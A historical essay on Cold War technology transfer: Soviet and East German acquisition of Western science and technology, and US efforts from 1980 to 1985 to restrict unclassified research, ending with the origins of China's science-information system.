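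The Soviets rated only 5 to 10 per cent of the requirements fulfilled between 1976 and 1980, or roughly 175 to 350, as the most significant for military research. About 76 per cent of the documents and equipment in this group were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise under Western control. Open material therefore made up more than 70 per cent of the documents but probably only about a quarter of the most important acquisitions, though the comparison is rough because the second figure includes equipment.

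The Office of the Secretary of Defense also broke the results down by collector. The Academy of Sciences, the GKNT and the committee for foreign economic relations, which worked mostly in the open, helped to meet a fifth of all fulfilled requirements but only about 5 per cent of the most significant ones. The intelligence services helped to meet about 90 per cent of the most significant ones. But 5 per cent is too low an estimate for open sources, because KGB and GRU officers also went to public conferences, and the American analysts credited what they brought back to the intelligence services. The quarter that was probably under no control is a better guide.

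Soviet military research used about half of the equipment the Soviets acquired, but only about 20 per cent of the documents.

None of these figures covers ordinary scientific reading. The VPK counted what collectors gathered in response to requirements, so its count left out cases such as a Soviet chemist finding an American result in one of VINITI's abstracts. The Corson panel had no doubt that open research had added to the Soviet Union's general stock of scientific knowledge. Nobody has quantified that contribution, and it may have been large.

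### Conference papers, fighter radars and the space shuttle

The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed seven scientific meetings from which KGB and GRU officers had brought back useful material, mostly on radar, optics and energy. The Soviets considered some of it among the most significant information they had for their military projects. Papers from one radar conference helped them suppress jamming and detect distant aircraft, and papers from another meeting helped them improve a radar for finding low-flying targets. The Soviets estimated that the material from the seven meetings saved them roughly 100 man-years of work.

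The KGB and GRU also obtained documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter, which finds a target and guides weapons to it. Soviet engineers based new radars on them, for detecting and attacking aircraft flying at lower altitude. They estimated that the documents saved five years of development and some 35 million rubles, and American analysts thought the saving in labour alone was probably more than 1,000 man-years. The Soviets copied, among other things, the radar's use of the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of separating a signal into its frequencies. Mathematicians had published that algorithm in 1965, but the F-18 documents showed how engineers had made it work in a fighter's radar.

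On these figures, one set of controlled documents was worth at least ten times as much as the papers from seven conferences. That probably overstates the typical difference, because the Office of the Secretary of Defense called the F-18 case one of the most successful exploitations of Western technology ever. The Office's man-years are also hard to compare with one another. It equated the conference savings of "millions of rubles" with 100 man-years, or at least 20,000 rubles each. Elsewhere it converted almost half a billion rubles into more than 100,000 man-years, or less than 5,000 rubles each. In rubles, the F-18 documents were still worth much more than the conference papers, though perhaps less than ten times as much.

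NASA's reports are the best evidence that open documents could be worth as much as stolen ones. They included the computer programs that American engineers had used to analyse the space shuttle's airframe. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, this unclassified material saved Soviet industry years of research and testing, and millions of rubles, as it developed a very similar shuttle. The reports were unusually useful because they contained detailed engineering that a journal article on aerodynamics would have left out, and because their readers worked in one of the world's two leading space industries and knew what to do with it.

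The Soviets did not get everything they wanted from NASA's public documents, and the KGB collected other papers on the shuttle's systems and heat shielding. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew only once, without a crew, in November 1988. The documents may have saved the Soviets a great deal of work on Buran, but the shuttle added little to their military strength.

### How far to trust the savings

The Americans who published the savings, like the Soviet managers who inflated them, had an interest in a high figure. In *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons*, published in the Christian Science Monitor, Grier (1985) reported that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had feuded for years with Commerce Department officials, who thought that tougher export controls would cost more in lost trade than they gained in security. Perle presented the white paper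 as proof that the Soviet effort was "vastly greater" than anyone had believed. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, told reporters that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up.

A congressional source warned Grier that converting rubles into dollars was tricky and that the true value might be much lower. The white paper supports this warning, since it converts Soviet purchases at about $2.80 to the ruble but savings on research at about $1.60. The numbers could also easily grow when repeated. Grier's article gives the Soviet savings as 500 million rubles a year, or $1.4 billion, but in the white paper those are the sums the VPK set aside for purchases.

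The recorded savings were smaller, at 1.4 billion rubles for 1976 to 1980, while the VPK reserved about 2.5 billion for purchases over the same five years. This makes the programme look less like a bargain than Weinberger suggested, though it may not have lost money. The VPK presumably did not spend the whole fund, since most requirements went unmet each year, and the savings estimates left out the value of having a better weapon.

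The claim that Western technology helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year is also weaker than it sounds, because in most cases the technology raised a project's "technical level", which could mean almost anything. Western material led the Soviets to change their technical approach in only about a hundred projects a year, although it also led them to start several hundred new ones.

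These biases probably distort the totals more than the ratio of open to controlled material, because a manager could exaggerate the value of a conference paper as easily as that of a stolen blueprint. But the ratio has its own problems. The collecting agencies saw the VPK's yearly report, so an official may have found it wise to praise what the KGB had taken risks to get. Western governments also controlled items because they expected them to be useful in weapons, so the Soviets were likely to find those items at least as useful as the rest.

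### The Corson panel's evidence

Three years earlier, the Corson panel had judged that scientific communication accounted for a very small part of the loss of military technology. *Current Knowledge About Unwanted Technology Transfer and Its Military Significance* (1982), the opening chapter of the panel's National Academies study, reports that investigators had documented serious losses, but none through open scientific communication.

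Almost all the specific complaints about universities concerned visitors from the Soviet bloc who had abused their status, for example by studying subjects outside the agreed programme or evading travel limits. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to a Soviet weapon. Some of the complaints were fairly weak. Deutch and colleagues noted that some intelligence officials were suspicious of visitors who spent too much time in the library, and remarked that most American researchers would be suspects by that standard.

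The panel's members acknowledged that they had little evidence. The government had told an interagency committee to examine technology transfer only in late 1981, and it had not yet sorted the incidents to show how much came from each source. Deutch and colleagues held just two meetings with intelligence officials. They also explained that the agencies had concentrated on espionage and illegal trade, which they considered the larger problems, and had paid no special attention to open communication apart from screening foreign visitors. If the agencies were hardly looking for losses through open communication, the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

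The panel's estimate therefore rested heavily on the opinion of officials. Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, told the Senate in May 1982 that Soviet and East European intelligence services had acquired about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology, by open as well as secret methods. He attributed most of the remainder to legal purchases and publications, and only a small percentage to scientists and students. Deutch and colleagues agreed with him about the scientists and students.

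They also doubted that mass reading of the open literature was an effective way to speed up technology transfer, though they had no useful data. The later estimate that only 20 per cent of documents went into military research gives their doubt some support, although 20 per cent of 100,000 documents a year is still 20,000.

The white paper of 1985 and the Corson panel's report are close on the academic channel, because 5 per cent of the most significant acquisitions is a very small part by most standards. The two seem to conflict because the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote in the white paper that the Soviet collection effort, and the Soviet ability to use what it collected, were far greater than people had believed. But most of the white paper's new evidence concerned spies, smuggled equipment and defence contractors.

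The two reports do differ over particular cases. The Corson panel knew of no significant loss through open scientific communication, while the white paper names public conferences and describes the Soviet radars that benefited from them. By 1985 the panel's statement that no cases were documented was out of date, but its estimate of how much such losses mattered relative to others had held up fairly well. Neither report settles what to do about NASA's engineering reports or the documents on missiles that the US government sold to the public. These were open sources, but they had little in common with a university physicist's paper, so evidence that such papers did little harm does not show that the engineering reports were harmless.

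### Copying computers and chips

The Soviet Union absorbed much Western technology by copying finished products. Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a study by the RAND research organisation for the Corson panel, traces the practice back to the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whom Stalin forced to copy the American B-29 bomber. A minister or political leader would give a design bureau a foreign device and order it to produce the same thing, which usually took years. Engineers who had done this complained that it set back Soviet work in the field by almost as long as they needed to master the foreign device. Alexander adds that the complaint may have been self-serving, since people were comparing these engineers unfavourably with Americans.

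Alexander thought the Soviets most often lacked know-how. Western scientists could pick it up by telephoning or visiting others in their field, but Russians often said that two of their ministries found it harder to deal with each other than two hostile countries did. Soviet weapon designers also had unreliable suppliers and demanding military customers, so they preferred parts that were already available and known to work.

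Basing the Ryad computers on IBM's 360 and 370 series saved the Soviet Union considerable time and labour and removed many of the risks of developing a new family of machines, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, an undated list. Soviet engineers relied on IBM's proprietary documents and on actual computers. The decision also tied later Soviet designs to IBM's. As the number of IBM-compatible machines in the Soviet Union grew, the CIA expected collectors to seek increasing amounts of IBM software, including each new operating system the company planned to build on.

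Soviet engineers copied chips even more closely. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. The KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and the Soviets kept the American number inside their own to avoid confusion. They also copied Texas Instruments' 5400/7400 series of circuits and used the copies in strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s. Collectors had easily acquired many types of Western chip for this purpose, so engineers could work from the chips themselves and did not have to rely on scientific papers.

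To copy a chip, engineers had to trace its connections, understand how they worked together and learn how to manufacture it. Tracing the connections became a bigger task with every generation, and by the mid-1980s American and Japanese chips were reaching hundreds of thousands of them. Manufacturing was the hardest part to learn from a sample, because a finished chip does not show everything the manufacturer did to make it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to require much better Western equipment and much more time for each circuit, and the Soviet Union to fall further behind as a result.

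Until then the Soviet Union had been catching up. American analysts estimated the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in 1985, and they attributed most of this progress to production equipment that the Soviets had bought or smuggled.

Open publications sometimes helped Soviet scientists win support for their projects, regardless of the publications' technical content. An American physicist told Alexander about Leonid Rudakov, who worked on particle beams and fusion at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Soviet officials had hesitated over Rudakov's programme until an American magazine named him in a 1977 article about beam weapons. After that, Rudakov said, he had all the money he needed. The story is second-hand, but Alexander found many other Soviet scientists who cited Western work to justify their projects.

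### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The estimates of how much the Soviet Union benefited all come from people with a stake in the answer. Economists have better evidence for East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran informants in West German firms, and a database of what they supplied happened to survive the end of the regime. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how the information affected East German industry between 1970 and 1989. The study measures espionage, not the reading of journals, but it is the most careful evidence there is on whether collected knowledge improved production.

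An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data in detail. Stasi evaluators recorded the date, source and subject of each of 189,725 items, which came from 2,968 informants. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match items to 16 industries. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) in East and West Germany. They tested whether, over three-year periods, the East closed the productivity gap with the West faster in industries about which the Stasi had just received more information. They allowed for the size of the initial gap, lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries in a given year, and patent applications as a rough measure of research.

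Stasi information did help East Germany close the gap with West Germany faster. But the Stasi chose where to spy, which could have distorted the estimate. It might have sent more informants into industries where it expected the East to fall behind, or where the East was about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran a separate test using only the flow of information predicted from informants already in place in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later priorities. Another test used the sudden loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably just retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the basic calculation. Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether Stasi information seemed to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany, which would have suggested a flaw in the method, and found that it did not.

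In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. By the 2017 figures, East German productivity in 1989 was about 35 per cent of the West German level, so it would have been about 30 per cent without the espionage. In the earlier version, the estimated effect was only about half as large, so its exact size evidently depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

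A small number of items produced most of the gain. The Stasi began grading information in 1980, and the 2.8 per cent of graded items it marked "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. The VPK's figures for its most significant acquisitions suggest a similar pattern. The grades were an imperfect guide, because in the 2017 version items with low marks also seemed to help, while those marked "valuable" did not. Industries already close to the West German level gained the most, presumably because their engineers could understand what they were given.

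Espionage also seems to have displaced research in East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries filed fewer patent applications after receiving more stolen information, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but the result fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's account of the Stasi archives. She considers the programme a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that good science needs, and because the state put more and more resources into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success on the whole, though Meyersson told an interviewer, in remarks reposted by the website OODA Loop, that it was "a way to keep up" and no way to become a world leader.

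The evidence from electronics supports both views. Electronics was the Stasi's main target, with about 100,000 items, yet West Germany's lead in productivity grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. The lead would have reached 562 per cent without the spying, according to the 2017 estimate. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered the chip and information on how to make it. Macrakis sees this project as the point where copying stopped working.

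The damage to research may not have lasted. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, traced more than 25,000 East German inventors through the patent records of reunified Germany. Those in fields where the Stasi had supplied more Western knowledge were more likely to find new employers and continue inventing after 1990. Although they may have patented less while copying, they had apparently learned things that West German firms would pay for.

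### What Americans took from Soviet science

The Soviet Union learned more from American science than the United States learned from Soviet science. Deutch and colleagues said this was mainly because the United States was ahead in most fields, and thought the exchange was much more even among senior researchers. American scientists who went on exchanges also brought back significant information about Soviet military technology.

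According to Alexander, Soviet physicists were strongest in theory and weakest where they needed modern equipment. An American engineer could therefore take an idea from a Soviet book and build on it with better computers and instruments than the book's author had.

The best-known example is Pyotr Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), which showed how to calculate the scattering of radio waves from objects with sharp edges. A radar wave that strikes a metal surface sets up electric currents in it, and these currents send a wave back towards the radar. The existing method, physical optics, treated each point as though it lay on a smooth, endless surface, which gave poor results near an edge. Ufimtsev worked out the additional currents that form there and added their effect, so engineers could predict how strongly a given shape would reflect radar.

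The US Air Force translated the book into English in 1971, so the American government was also reading its rival's open literature. According to *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a short biographical web page, Soviet institutions paid almost no attention to the work. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed's Skunk Works, read the translation and turned the method into a computer program within months. *Physical theory of diffraction*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, confirms that the theory was central to Lockheed's design of stealth aircraft. Lockheed used it for the F-117, and Northrop later used it for the B-2 bomber.

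The Ufimtsev case shows that the country that publishes an idea may not be the one best able to use it. Soviet designers could read his book nine years before the Americans had a translation, but Overholser had a powerful computer and an employer that wanted an aircraft that radar could not detect. People remember the case because the outcome was so unusual, and most translated Soviet books surely led to nothing like it.

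American researchers also learned of the radio-frequency quadrupole, a device that helps focus some particle beams, from Soviet journals in the 1970s. By 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, was using it in its work on beam weapons. Pentagon officials told Grier that Soviet articles on particle beams and similar subjects had since stopped appearing. They concluded from the missing papers that the other side had found a military use for the research, much as Flyorov had in 1942.

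## The American attempt to restrict unclassified science, 1980–1985

In the early 1980s the US government also tried to keep some research, including unclassified work, from the Soviet bloc. It relied on powers that Congress and earlier presidents had created mainly to protect military documents and control shipments of goods.

### Legal powers over talks and papers

Classification was the strictest of these powers. Under an executive order that President Reagan signed in April 1982, about 7,000 officials could classify information if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. The National Academies panel under Dale Corson pointed out that they could classify only information the government owned, produced or controlled. This could include work done under a federal grant, but generally not a professor's independent discovery. The order exempted basic research with no clear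 connection to national security. But a grantee who believed that a new result needed to be classified had to protect it while officials decided, so the rules could delay a talk on work that was still unclassified.

Two sets of export rules covered information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) applied to weapons and technical data about them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to goods and data with both civilian and military uses. Under ITAR, sharing such technical data with a foreign national counted as an export, even inside the United States. A physicist who described a military infrared sensor to an audience in California could need a licence if a Soviet engineer was in the room. Under the EAR, a conversation could count as an export if the speaker knew that the data would leave the country.

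The EAR exempted data already available in publications or at open conferences, ordinary university teaching, and scientific information with no direct and significant connection to industrial processes. ITAR exempted published data but little else that scientists produced. A new finding was therefore most exposed to the controls when its author first presented it. Anyone could send the paper to Moscow once a journal had printed it, but a talk on the same finding a month earlier might have needed a licence.

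Before 1980 the export rules seldom affected unclassified science, because the licensing offices dealt mostly with hardware. The State Department's office handled 35,800 applications in the 1981 fiscal year, and its officials estimated that at most ten a year came from universities. The First Amendment was also an obstacle. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld applying ITAR to technical data, but only to data significantly and directly related to particular items on the government's munitions list. The Justice Department advised that applying the export rules more broadly to scientific communication might well be unconstitutional.

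Research contracts avoided much of this difficulty because a university that accepted the money had agreed to the terms. In January 1982 a Pentagon advisory group proposed that some university researchers submit their papers to the Pentagon before publication. The Pentagon would have 30 to 60 days to respond, and researchers would have to change a sensitive paper or get an export licence for it. The proposal would have restricted publication even within the United States, and the government was not then using the export rules to do that.

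Visa officers could refuse a foreign scientist entry, and the State Department could ask a host university to keep a visitor away from certain work. These measures limited which foreign scientists had access to research without restricting what researchers could say.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed the government to order patent applicants not to disclose their inventions, even if they had no government funding. An order also barred them from presenting papers on the invention. In the 1979 fiscal year, the Patent Office sent about 5 per cent of more than 100,000 applications to defence agencies for review, according to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982). The reviews led to 243 new secrecy orders, of which about 40 concerned unclassified research.

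### Foreign visitors and the chip programme

The Carter administration began applying these powers to scientific meetings in February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a magnetic method of storing computer data, that they would need an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries. That month, the State Department also said it would deny visas to eight Soviet scientists who planned to attend a meeting on laser fusion.

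The next dispute was over American laboratories, where the Pentagon was paying universities and companies to develop very fast integrated circuits for weapons. In December 1980 the programme's director suggested that the export rules might apply to its unclassified results, and that only American citizens and immigrants should work on it. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote in protest that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify all of it, which would be self-defeating because most university scientists would sooner change fields. Ackland and Atlas (1982) reported in the Chicago Tribune article *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* that several major universities had stayed out of the programme.

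A year later the State Department asked four universities to restrict a visit by Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. They were to show him only theoretical work and nothing funded by the Pentagon, even if it was unclassified. Stanford refused to receive him on those terms. According to Ackland and Atlas, the State Department seemed to give way and then denied him a visa.

Some of the enforcement had little to do with scientific content. In April 1982 customs officers seized a computer tape of the Science Citation Index, an index of published papers that Garfield's institute had been sending to Hungary for years. They objected to the tape's technology, not the information on it. In May, officers searched Chinese graduate students who were boarding a flight home from New York and apparently found nothing sensitive.

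### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, was the one field in which researchers agreed to let an intelligence agency see their papers before publication. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the dispute to 1977, when the IEEE received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might violate the arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

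In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, had asked the National Science Foundation to fund their research. In 1980 the NSA told the Foundation that publishing the results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men apply to the NSA for money instead. The Foundation funded both anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to give the Foundation up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying before he published them.

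A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, worked out a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Under the voluntary system they recommended, authors would send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors.

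Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried instead that voluntary review might let a "blockbuster" paper through, and some of the code equipment it was designing was meant to stay in use until 2030. The 46 papers show that review could be quick and cause little friction. They are weaker evidence that it protected anything, because an author with a damaging result was free not to submit it.

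Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could easily copy the system. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it could tell which papers mattered. Secrecy in this field could also damage security, because American businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data.

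### Admiral Inman's warning

In January 1982, Bobby Inman, who had run the NSA during much of this dispute and was by then deputy director of the CIA, addressed the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994) reproduces a Washington Post report of the speech. Inman predicted that if scientists did not voluntarily let intelligence agencies review their work, there would be a "tidal wave" of public outrage and laws restricting them. That March, he told a House hearing that he regretted the phrase but had been trying to goad scientists into acting before the government did.

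The phrase does not appear in *Classifying Science* (Inman, 1982), the text that *Aviation Week* printed in February. There Inman proposed that peer reviewers consider possible harm to the nation both before research began and before publication. Besides cryptography, he mentioned computer hardware and software, electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures. He wanted quick appeals, and compensation for scientists whose work the government restricted. He argued that it made little difference to the country whether a foreign service copied data from a library journal or got it from an agent. He also pointed out that professors already accepted limits on publication from companies protecting trade secrets, and he saw no reason why national security deserved less.

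Scientists had complained that the government never showed them its evidence. Inman replied that the reasons for protecting something were often more sensitive than the thing itself, and that congressional committees could check them in private. This answer is reasonable for a single classified programme, but less convincing as grounds for reviewing papers across half a dozen fields, because the authors would have to take the need for review on trust.

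William Carey, the executive officer of the AAAS, answered Inman in the same issue. He conceded that published American work could be very useful to Soviet science, but he thought suppressing it would do more harm. Carey blamed censorship and secrecy for much of the weakness of Soviet research, and expected the CIA's reviewers to search proposals for key words and issue secrecy orders on that basis. He preferred "security by achievement" to security by concealment. He did not oppose all controls, but wrote that if cryptography needed the automatic secrecy that covered nuclear weapons, officials should make that case to Congress.

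### The San Diego meeting

The largest intervention came that August, at a symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) in San Diego. The topics included infrared optics and laser communications. On the morning of 22 August, the day before the meeting opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that presenting "strategic" information might violate its export rules. The Defense Department had been telling authors to withdraw their papers, and many found out only when they arrived. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to withdraw two papers on atmospheric physics. He told Ackland and Atlas that everything in the papers came from the open literature or his group's own experiment.

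Authors withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers, according to the National Academies, though early press reports put the number at 90 to 100. Government employees or people with Pentagon funding were due to present most of the withdrawn papers, so the Pentagon could act as an employer or customer and did not need to test the export rules in court.

Pentagon officials were concerned about four Russians at the meeting. A Pentagon spokesman told *Science News* that most of the withdrawn papers contained information useful for designing equipment on the munitions list, and that ITAR therefore required a licence to present them to such an audience. He blamed the late notice on contractors who had sent in their papers only two or three weeks before the meeting. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the action had averted "a significant security disaster".

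It is hard to accept that this was true of every paper. In *What price security?* (February 1983), Corson put the number withdrawn at nearly 150 and reported that many were likely to be cleared and appear in the published proceedings. VINITI could presumably have bought a copy. For those papers, the government had at most delayed the Russians by some months and denied them whatever they might have learned by asking questions.

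### Arguments before the Corson panel

The National Academies' Corson panel was finishing its work when the San Diego meeting took place. The Pentagon was one of its sponsors, and its 19 members included a former director of the NSA and a former under secretary of defense. Officials could show the panel little past damage from open science, so they relied partly on a forecast. They said that Soviet collectors increasingly wanted new technologies that came directly out of research, and that universities were doing more work on manufacturing processes. They expected collectors to turn to universities as the United States and its allies closed other routes.

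The panel thought it was too early to tell. It noted that the other routes were still wide open, and that basic research would help the Soviet military only in the long run, by which time the same knowledge would probably be available outside the United States. The 1985 white paper showed the VPK naming three times as many American campuses as in the late 1970s. This supports the officials' claim that Soviet interest was growing, but it does not show that controls elsewhere caused the growth, much of which came before those controls tightened.

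Officials also argued that individually harmless items could reveal something sensitive when a collector put them together. NSDD-145, Reagan's September 1984 directive on computer and telecommunications security, rested partly on this reasoning. For example, a budget line, a list of conference speakers and a paper on an unusual alloy might together reveal a secret aircraft. The Soviet Union had the staff to make such connections, and Flyorov had drawn a correct conclusion from even less. But the argument applies to almost any publication. An official who accepts it can no longer clear a paper by showing that the paper itself is harmless, and nobody can know in advance which other items a collector will have.

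In an argument close to Carey's, the panel said the United States was safer developing new technology quickly than trying to hide what it had, a policy it called "security by accomplishment". It warned that restrictions meant for foreigners would also slow communication among Americans. Scientists would find fewer of one another's mistakes, and good students would avoid the restricted fields, which would be the ones most important to the military. The panel's example was the transistor. Information about it circulated freely in the early 1950s, and the National Academies credited this with much of the later American lead in electronics and computers.

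This strategy depends on American firms and armed forces using new findings faster than Soviet ones could. The panel believed they did, because American industry was better at absorbing new technology. It acknowledged, but had not been able to investigate, the counter-argument that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and so might get a new idea into service sooner. The panel also did not measure the harm done by secrecy. Its evidence was examples such as the transistor and the testimony of scientists and executives, many of whom disliked restrictions anyway.

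### The gray-area criteria

The National Academies panel recommended no limits on access or communication for the great majority of university research, basic or applied. The panel said officials should consider classifying government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Some limits short of classification might be justified in a few "gray areas" between the two. A technology fell into a gray area only if it met all four of the following criteria.

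| The panel's criterion | Question to ask of another technology |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications. | Will a result published now be in use within a few years, or is the field mature? |
| Officials can identify a direct military use for it, or it is dual-use (useful to civilians as well as armed forces) and involves "process or production-related techniques". | Can anyone name the military use? If the technology is also civilian, does the research explain how to make something? |
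| Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage. | Could this particular rival turn the information into a military advantage soon, given its industry and skills? |
| The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls. | If American scientists kept quiet, could the rival learn the same thing elsewhere? |

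The panel considered some examples. Research on monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies made in the laboratory, was moving quickly but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamics had clear military uses, but it was a mature field that would give the Soviets little in the near term. Part of microelectronics came closest to qualifying, because university research on dense integrated circuits could merge directly into manufacturing methods.

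The third criterion is the hardest to apply because it requires judging how well the recipient could absorb the information, and the panel had found only fragmentary evidence on that. The fourth can also be ambiguous. Fermi's 1940 figure for carbon met the first two criteria and arguably the third. German physicists could measure carbon themselves, so on one reading the United States was not the only source, and someone applying the test strictly might have published the figure. But the Germans got the number wrong, so Fermi's figure was probably the result most worth withholding.

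Even in a gray area, the panel would have allowed only two kinds of restriction, both written into the research agreement beforehand. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on a project it funded, but could not keep them out of classrooms or university buildings. It could also require authors to send it a manuscript when they submitted the paper to a publisher. It would then have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them, and the university kept the right to publish. The government would have to keep a regular count of the restrictions it imposed. The panel also said that officials should not use ITAR or the EAR for gray areas in government-funded university research.

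The Harvard Crimson's *Ex CIA Official Forsees New Government Science Links* (1982) reported that the panel's report had made Inman, who had left the government by then, optimistic. But the restrictions kept spreading. A Harvard report of February 1985, excerpted in the Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, found that several federal agencies required review before publication, even for research with no connection to national security. Harvard had its own interest in the matter, but the report also cited National Academy staff, who said that officials were stretching the existing rules.

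### National Security Decision Directive 189

Reagan settled much of the dispute on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, fundamental research is to remain unrestricted as far as possible. This means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the government must do so by classifying it, and agencies are to decide whether to classify it before they award the money. They may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report the work unless a statute allows it. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) reprints the directive.

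The directive went further than the Corson panel in protecting fundamental research, because it left no room for a gray area with 60-day reviews. But its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, so the panel's main example, campus work that turns into a chip-making process, could fall outside it. The directive also does not apply to research that a company funds itself.

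The exception for statutes kept in force the export control laws, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act, which a president could not have repealed by directive. The export rules came to include a similar protection. By 2001 the EAR defined fundamental research in nearly the same words as the directive, according to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), although the provision did not cover certain encryption software.

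The Pentagon published its white paper on Soviet collection in the same month as NSDD-189. The two did not conflict, because the white paper was mainly about espionage and smuggling, which the directive left illegal.

The directive remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed that it would stay in effect while the government reviewed its export controls. The Congressional Research Service (2004) still described selective classification as the current method, but noted that the publications causing concern at the time fell outside the areas that classification and export controls had traditionally covered. The government was setting up an advisory board for biology. In 2007 the National Research Council argued that the directive would be just as necessary if the threat were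 more economic than physical.

Presidential directives of this kind normally remain in force until a president replaces or revokes them. No president is publicly known to have revoked NSDD-189, so it probably still applies in 2026, alongside the research-security rules the government has added since 2018.

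## How China built its system for collecting foreign science and technology, 1956–2026

China began to organise its reading of foreign science in 1956, four years after the Soviet Academy of Sciences founded VINITI. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a twelve-year plan for science and technology. Under Article 57, information workers were to report new work at home and abroad quickly, so that Chinese researchers would save time and avoid repeating others' work. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi 2013) draws on Chinese histories of the system to describe what happened next. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started an information institute the same year, which became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) in 1958. The Academy also opened a university for information workers, the only one known in the world, with departments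 of information, translation and library science.

In 1958, delegates to a national meeting produced five documents on the system's methods, structure, secrecy rules and training. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says Chinese monitoring of foreign science is still based on "statutes dating to 1958", which are probably these documents.

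The Chinese word for this work is *qingbao*, which means both "information" and "intelligence". Translators have to choose one, so an institute that appears in English as an intelligence organisation may be mostly a library.

The new system had much in common with VINITI. Mikhailov, VINITI's director, argued that only a centralised service could cover the world's literature and avoid duplicated effort, and article 57 had similar aims. China was copying many kinds of Soviet institutions in those years. Firmer evidence of Soviet influence on Chinese theory comes from later, when Chinese specialists credited Soviet scholars with naming "intelligence science" in 1962 and cited a translation of a book by Mikhailov. But Miao Qihao, a former director of ISTIC's Shanghai branch, said the Chinese system had combined intelligence with ordinary library work from the start. The Soviet Union had mostly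 kept the two apart, with library work in VINITI and intelligence in the VPK.

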